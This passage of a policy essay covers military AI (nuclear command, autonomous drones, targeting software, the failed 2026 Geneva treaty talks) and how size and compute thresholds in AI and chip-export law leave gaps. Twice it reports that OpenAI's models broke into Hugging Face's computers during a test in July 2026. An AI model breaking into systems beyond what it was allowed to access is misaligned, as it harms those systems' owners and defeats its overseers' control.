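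That information can matter as much as who gives the order. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who receives a warning may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had made that assessment and sent Soviet leaders a confident warning, they could have kept full control of the decision and still retaliated against an attack that wasn't happening.

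In late 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed this wider problem in a resolution urging nuclear-armed countries to keep humans in control of the command and communications systems that use AI, not just of the final order. The resolution isn't binding, yet the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. An American defence act from December 2024 comes closer to a binding rule. It states as national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but it sets no penalty.

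In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Then, on 20 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Donald Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

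If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. But the word "major" works like a threshold, and a drone attack on one trench presumably falls below it. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would include that attack. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

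There is also reason to wait for China's account of any nuclear talks between Trump and Xi. After a summit in May, Trump said they had a very good understanding on denuclearisation, but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his own statement, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

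The pilot of a small attack drone needs a radio link to see through its camera and steer. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone compares each new camera image with the last, follows the marked shape and steers towards it without any further signal.

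Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use fewer than one and a half drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. These are wartime estimates, not results from controlled tests, but even half that improvement would be useful to an army.

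In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That number is less than 2 per cent of the number of drones Ukraine builds in a year. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it had hidden in lorries to attack Russian airfields in June 2025 used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal.

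In all these cases a person had chosen the target, or at least the type of target and where to find it. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could go further, using a commercial Nvidia processor to search an area and pick its own target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently in a few instances, but not yet widely. So terminal guidance is already an ordinary military product, while drones that choose whom to attack still seem rare.

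### Software that proposes targets

Other programs do not control weapons. The American Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to pick out possible targets. It also helps officers match those targets with available weapons, but a person still approves each strike. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion in May 2025, and NATO bought a version that spring.

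Human approval of a strike is a weaker check when the reviewer spends less time on it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check every target independently.

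The pace has increased since then. *The Guardian* reported in November 2026 that the United States and Israel had used AI-enabled targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes the report, notes that the newspaper gave no source for these figures. *The Guardian* also cited investigative reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour.

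That would be one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 50 officers shared the work, each would have three minutes per target. That might be enough to confirm that a target is a radar station, but rarely enough to find out who is inside a house.

### What the Geneva definition leaves out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members could not agree to ban landmines or cluster munitions. An expert group there has been drafting a text for several years. The 2025 version of the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks.

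Unlike a strategic arms treaty, the definition sets no minimum size, range or explosive charge, so a drone carrying a hand grenade could qualify as easily as an unmanned bomber. Whether a weapon is excluded depends instead on what the human does.

Targeting software such as Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike and a separate weapon carries it out. This is a gap if the purpose is to ensure that humans make real decisions about whom to kill. An officer who accepts every suggestion after 20 seconds has intervened under the definition, although the result may differ little from letting the machine fire.

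Terminal guidance is harder to classify. When a pilot marks a vehicle and the drone follows it, the pilot has selected the target and the drone only tracks it. But if smoke hides the vehicle and the software locks on to a similar one when the smoke clears, the software has arguably identified and attacked a target by itself, and the pilot may have no link to stop it. A treaty could address this by limiting how long or how far a drone may fly after losing contact, but that would introduce a threshold.

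China has proposed a much narrower definition than the expert group's. A weapon would count only if, among other things, it operated without human intervention throughout its mission, could not be stopped once launched, and could learn and expand its abilities in unexpected ways. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a ban based on this definition would leave out almost everything in use in Ukraine, including the V2U.

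### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members meet every five years or so to review it, and supporters of a treaty hoped to begin negotiations at the November 2026 conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a separate treaty, attached to the convention, that binds the countries that join it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028.

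They had wide support. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. An "instrument" need not be binding, so the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a better measure of support for a treaty. The campaign made that count halfway through the conference, and according to Jurist, a legal news service, it includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

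But the convention works by consensus, so in practice any of its 128 members can block a decision. It last produced a protocol in 2003. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the members spent the last night weakening the mandate, hoping Russia and the United States would accept it. The changes below come from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group campaigning for a treaty.

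| When | What the proposed text called for |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | A protocol, then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
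| By 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The members adopted the final version on 21 November. It gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The members will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the draft is finished, and that decision will again require consensus.

Russia says humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. On the last night of the talks, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations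 of any kind.

The United States prefers voluntary norms and proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that countries can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Americans had at least looked for a compromise while the Russians were deliberately stalling. Løvold's headline blames both countries without making that distinction.

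Opposition to a binding treaty may also be wider than the October vote suggests. Bot Mutiny lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as favouring a voluntary agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as willing to consider a protocol. Some of these governments probably preferred a voluntary text but would not have blocked a binding one, which let Russia take most of the blame.

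The case for relying on existing law has some merit. A guided drone that hits the vehicle its pilot chose is likely to kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage, and a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded street is already breaking the law. Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing rules are designed for human judgement. A soldier can notice that an enemy is wounded or trying to surrender, and a court can put the soldier on trial. Nobody has established who should be held responsible for a machine's mistake, or how certain a target identification must be before the machine attacks.

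Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others would focus on its shortcomings. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still produce a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the Geneva group has not settled whether its text will be one, so a country that dislikes the draft can insist that it remain voluntary.

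Supporters could leave the forum, as Canada did to get the landmine treaty. They could then set their own voting rules and include countries such as Egypt, which is not a member of the convention and protested on the last day about being shut out of the talks. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out.

### Military exclusions in AI law

Armies are mostly exempt from general AI laws as well. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Here the purpose criterion excludes systems from the law instead of bringing them under it. A company that sells image-recognition software to both farmers and soldiers still has to follow the Act, but a version made only for steering attack drones is exempt, regardless of the size of its model.

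Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Countries may also exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

These exclusions don't prove that European governments were protecting particular weapons. The Council of Europe's founding statute has kept defence out of its work since 1949, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. Both bodies would have struggled to write military rules even if every government had wanted them. Still, neither text specifies who should write those rules instead.

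The United States has a policy specifically for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected don't need this review, so most drones with terminal guidance would be exempt.

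The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, including autonomous ones. Software that chose which computers to attack and broke in, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, would fall outside the directive even if the Pentagon had built it as a weapon. The Pentagon has other procedures for approving cyber operations, but the directive's checks on autonomy don't apply. The directive is also an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

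### Why the nuclear pledge was easier

The Lima statement covers the largest weapons and leaves out the ones that soldiers use every day, but this resembles the split between strategic and tactical nuclear weapons less closely than it seems to. SALT and its successors were formal agreements that limited missiles, and satellites or inspectors could check compliance. The Lima statement limits no weapons, and neither country is known to have changed anything because of it. It also leaves no gap for tactical nuclear weapons, because "nuclear weapons" covers warheads of any range or yield.

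The nuclear pledge and a drone treaty are both hard to verify, so verification can't explain why states accepted one and refused the other. No outsider can check whether a human in Washington or Beijing made a decision about nuclear weapons. Two drones with the same camera and processor may differ only in a software setting that requires the pilot to mark the target, and an army could change that setting the same day an inspector checked it.

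A country could gain more by secretly breaking a promise to limit autonomous weapons than by secretly breaking one to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. A government might want an automatic launch system because it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. But such a system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so there is little point in building one secretly. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating is so small that a promise can survive without inspections. A country that secretly let its drones choose targets, however, could win battles with them.

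Disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon doesn't explain the failure in Geneva very well either. On the last night, Russia rejected wording on whether to negotiate and whether to prohibit anything, and an agreed definition would not have removed those objections.

Usefulness fits the evidence best, though Ukraine is harder to explain. It depends on drones more than almost any other country, yet it was among those willing to support a new protocol, possibly because it expects a treaty to allow drones whose pilots choose the target. Similarly, China can support a ban because, under its own definition, it would have to give up almost nothing. Definitions matter here mainly because they determine which useful weapons a country would lose.

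Biden and Xi also gave up little in their nuclear pledge. They promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and presidents already don't want to hand their most important decision to a machine. The United States and Russia voted against the UN resolution that called for human control over the systems that inform and transmit the decision, where AI could save valuable minutes. They may have had other objections to the text, but the pattern suggests that support shrinks when a promise affects equipment that armed forces want.

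The pledge is still worth having, because fear of a surprise attack could one day tempt governments to automate launch. But it is poor evidence that the same governments will accept limits on drones. In 1995, members of the Geneva forum did ban a small weapon, lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to depend on it. By the time the expert group finishes its draft in 2028, however, armies will have had several more years to build their tactics around autonomous drones.

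## Whether every threshold leaves a gap

Thresholds split systems into two groups, but the harm those systems can do rarely jumps at the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, observes that most risks vary continuously. Wherever the line is drawn, some harmful systems will therefore usually fall just below it. How much this gap matters depends on how much harm those systems do, what it would cost to check them, and whether their makers can choose which side of the line to be on.

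### A model of the gap

Suppose each system *i* has a measured size *x*ᵢ and an expected harm *h*ᵢ (the chance of harm multiplied by how bad it would be), and a rule applies only to systems larger than a threshold *T*. The gap is the total expected harm from the rest:

gap(*T*) = Σ *h*ᵢ, over all systems with *x*ᵢ ≤ *T*

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Systems | Number | Expected harm each | Total harm |
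|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Small | 900 | 0.2 | 180 |

If the rule covers only large systems, inspectors have 10 to check and the gap is 630. If it also covers medium systems, they have 100 to check and the gap falls to 180. Covering all systems closes the gap but takes 1,000 checks.

Now suppose that each check costs 1 and prevents half of a system's expected harm. Checking a medium system prevents 2.5 units of harm, which is worth the cost. Checking a small one prevents 0.1, a tenth of what it costs. The best threshold in this example leaves a gap of 180 on purpose. More generally, it makes sense to lower the threshold for as long as

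*e* × *h*(*T*) > *c*

where *e* is the share of harm that a check prevents, *h*(*T*) is the average expected harm of systems at the line, and *c* is the cost of a check. So a gap isn't automatically a mistake. It is one if checking the systems below the line would prevent more harm than it cost.

The gap can be zero in three situations. The first is when nothing below the threshold can do the harm, which was nearly true of Japan's 600-ton torpedo boats. The second is when the threshold is zero and inspectors can enforce it. If they can't detect anything smaller than some size *D*, the effective threshold is the larger of *T* and *D*, so a nuclear test limit of zero still leaves room for tiny secret tests. The third is when another criterion catches the dangerous systems that the threshold misses, as the European Commission's power to designate smaller AI models is meant to do. If officials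 use such a power on only one dangerous small model in ten, it closes about a tenth of the gap.

### When makers design to the limit

So far the model treats sizes as fixed, but makers choose them. Suppose a company would like to build a system of size *x*\*, above the threshold, and let *v*(*x*) be what a system of size *x* is worth to it. The company will stay at or below the line if

*v*(*x*\*) − *v*(*T*) < *K*

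where *K* is the cost of complying. Light duties therefore produce little avoidance. Few AI companies would train a worse model just to escape writing a report for California. A rule that bans a product or closes a large market has a much higher *K*, and a company will accept a bigger sacrifice to avoid it.

Avoiding a threshold is harmless, or even helpful, if making a system smaller also makes it less dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute thresholds are hard to avoid because training a model with less compute generally makes it less capable. The legal economist Louis Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about exemptions for small firms in 2019. He found that a firm's incentive to shrink until it is exempt can be too strong but also too weak. Avoidance does harm when a maker can reduce the number a rule measures and keep the ability the rule is meant to restrict. Nvidia,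 which designs most of the chips used for AI, did this repeatedly under American export rules.

### The chips Nvidia designed for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for the links that connect a chip to others.

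| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800 followed in 2023, with processing performance more than three times the limit. Both chips exceeded that limit and were legal because of their link speed, so lowering the limit would not have banned either one.

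Slow links hamper training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside part of each chip's processing capacity to manage the traffic between them. The H800 still offered most of what Nvidia's customers wanted, and Nvidia kept a market worth billions of dollars.

BIS revised the rule in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the agency dropped link speed, the measure Nvidia had designed around. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and it had a high "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). Officials said this would capture the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. It would also stop companies from buying more small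 chips to get the same total computing power. A lower tier covered some chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower tier, and a density of about 2.9. That put it as close to the limit as any treaty cruiser. Nvidia also sold Chinese gamers a version of its RTX 4090 graphics card with 11 per cent fewer processing cores, which brought its TPP just under 4,800.

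The H20 was poor at training, since it takes nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But it had faster memory than the H100, and the rule didn't measure memory. When a chip runs a language model for a single user, it has to read all the parameters in use from memory to produce each token. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. So the H20 could be better than the banned H100 at running some models, and this mattered more as developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

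In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. By then Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter. The 2023 revision had come a year after the original rule, and the H20 restriction took another 18 months. Each change covered the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous rule, but only after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

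### Where the chip rules stand now

The government then changed direction and said in July 2025 that it would license the H20. In January 2026 it went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

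Two conditions in the January rule address weaknesses in the earlier rules. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so nobody can design a new chip to fit the rule. A company may also ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The 2022 and 2023 limits applied to each chip separately, so a buyer could make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

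Renting computing power was a different kind of gap, because export rules apply when a chip crosses a border, and a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Malaysia doesn't move any chips. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that sells computing power to Chinese firms this way. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

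A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap with another threshold. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

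Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at full speed, 10^15 operations a second each, they could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 50 days, or perhaps in four or five months at more realistic speeds. A Chinese company could also rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres, although that would make training a single model harder. The new threshold should therefore stop Chinese firms from renting enough chips for the largest training runs, but still let them rent enough to train the kind of model that surprised American companies in January 2025.

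The same rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That scheme would have controlled exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Even if nobody tries to avoid a compute threshold, better algorithms will gradually weaken it. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues put scores from many AI tests on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a threshold that is meant to keep catching the same capability must drop tenfold every

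12 × log(10) / log(*r*) months

For *r* = 6, that is 12 × 1 / 0.778, or about 15 months. The table also shows the rate of 3 that MIRI's draft treaty uses and the highest estimate cited there, 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold drop | Where a threshold of 10^26 should be after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
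| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 400 after two years, so the sixfold figure is too uncertain to write into law as a constant. The rate can change from year to year. It can also vary with model size, since a method that saves a lot in a very large training run may save little in a small one. If so, small models will catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

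*Training Compute Thresholds* gives several reasons to raise thresholds rather than lower them. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are safe, and society may get better at defending itself. Cheaper computing will also push more small developers over a fixed threshold. Suppose that, if algorithms stood still, better defences would multiply the compute needed for the least capable model worth worrying about by *a* each year. The right threshold then falls by a factor of *r*/*a* a year, and stays the same if *r* and *a* are equal. Software companies can fix flaws quickly, so *a* might be fairly high for hacking. It is probably much lower for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update.

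A threshold meant to pick out the largest training runs also has to rise, because those runs have been growing about fourfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 would have to reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to follow the frontier or a particular danger, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. The EU AI Act leans towards the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models.

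### How many models each threshold would cover

Lowering a threshold adds models to check. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning's middle estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (scenarios range from 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528).

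Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, which relies partly on outsiders' estimates of training compute. Since outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train Claude, the number of models above 10^26 may be growing more slowly than either forecast implies.

The number of models that a lower threshold would add is easier to estimate. Kumar and Manning assume, from data for 2017 to 2023, that each tenfold band of model size receives between 8 and 12.6 times as much of the total training compute as the band below it. This implies roughly equal numbers of models in each band. They forecast 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26, so a further cut to 10^24 might add about 80 more, bringing the total to about 250 by the end of 2028. That total is a lower bound because the database leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 and considered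 only 156 of them notable.

A regulator could handle even a few hundred models over several years. Chemical weapons inspectors used to visit about 240 industrial sites a year. A threshold of 10^24 would be manageable if most developers only had to notify the regulator and submit a few test results. It would be much harder to justify if every model needed a full safety framework and an outside audit.

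### Comparing the remedies

Legislators don't have to rely on one fixed number. The main alternatives fail in different ways, so some of them work better together.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tiers | Medium-sized systems, with lighter duties | More definitions and more borderline cases | Makers design below the lowest tier |
| Thresholds that regulators can change | Systems that become dangerous as technology improves | Expert staff, and less certainty for companies | Officials act too late or give in to pressure |
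| Capability tests | Dangerous models of any size, if someone tests them | Expensive testing, mostly after training | Tests miss abilities, and nobody tests most small models |
| Rules for companies | All of a large developer's models, including unreleased ones | Paperwork for some harmless projects | Small developers and users of open models fall outside |
| Purpose criteria | Systems of any size that someone means to misuse | Investigations, and uncertainty about what is legal | Owners hide their purpose, and accidents have none |

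Spreading duties across tiers reduces the incentive to stay below any one threshold. If duties that cost a company $100 all begin at one threshold, the company will give up as much as $99 to avoid crossing it. If the same duties begin in four steps of $25 each, it will give up no more than $24 to avoid any one step. But a tiered rule still has a lowest threshold, and the H20 chip fell just below it.

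Chip rules also show the benefits and risks of letting regulators move a threshold. BIS could rewrite its limits without a vote in Congress or a public comment period beforehand, yet it still took most of a year to restrict the A800 and more than a year to restrict the H20. The same freedom let the government loosen the rules within months. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported. An automatic schedule would be harder to delay. A law could halve its threshold every six months unless the regulator published reasons not to. The threshold would then fall by a factor of four each year, which is within the range of the estimates, and mistakes would usually lead to some unnecessary reports.

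Lowering a threshold achieves little if nobody can check who has crossed it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify the compute figures that companies report. Cloud providers' billing records could help now, but they don't cover companies that own their chips. Meters built into the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year for five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate, the compute needed for today's capabilities would fall by a factor of about 19,000, and much of the training worth metering could run on a few chips.

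### Tests, purposes and companies

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that matches the law's aim, which favours capability tests if the aim is to prevent misuse. They then consider how early and how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. *Training Compute Thresholds* rejects capability tests as a first filter because they give results too late.

But a regulator could supplement the first filter with a short automated test of popular open models, whatever their training compute, and require a full assessment of any that scored as well as a model already known to be dangerous. This would catch distilled models without requiring an estimate of *r*. It would come too late to stop the release of an open model, but it would at least warn the people who have to defend against it.

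Purpose criteria avoid measurement but leave more to judgement. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content officials settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit conduct that is common and similar, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow also warned against comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, since a rule can be as detailed as its writers like. On this view, a compute threshold leaves a gap because it depends on a single number, not because it is a rule.

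Kaplow's argument suggests that AI law should place a broad duty of care on the few frontier companies, whose models differ and change quickly, and set simple rules for the thousands of people who modify small models. California's frontier law does almost the reverse, imposing detailed duties on frontier companies and none on anyone below its threshold. A ban on misuse covers small models too, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody intended, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

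Rules for companies are better suited to such accidents. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as a whole instead of to particular models. One trigger they suggested was spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company above that line would have duties covering its security, its internal use of AI and all its models, so it couldn't avoid them by training a model with slightly less compute. Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations would clearly be covered.

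Bommasani and colleagues are wary of setting thresholds by general company characteristics, such as the number of employees. A headcount test would miss small firms that can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and would catch huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending would exclude most of those huge companies and also cover a rich laboratory with no revenue. But DeepSeek might have spent too little to meet that threshold either.

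Companies can also get round such rules by working through one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, a chip exporter has needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. Chinese firms could still rent the chips from a company based in Singapore. An AI law based on spending would need to count research that a developer pays others to do, and treat companies under common control as one company.

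For large developers, a spending test combined with a low compute threshold looks better than either alone. The spending test would cover all of a big company's models, and the compute threshold would bring in laboratories that spend less but still train substantial models. Neither would reach a person who downloads an open model and retrains it at home. For that person, the realistic controls are criminal law, checks on dangerous materials such as synthetic DNA, and any precautions the original developer took before releasing the model.
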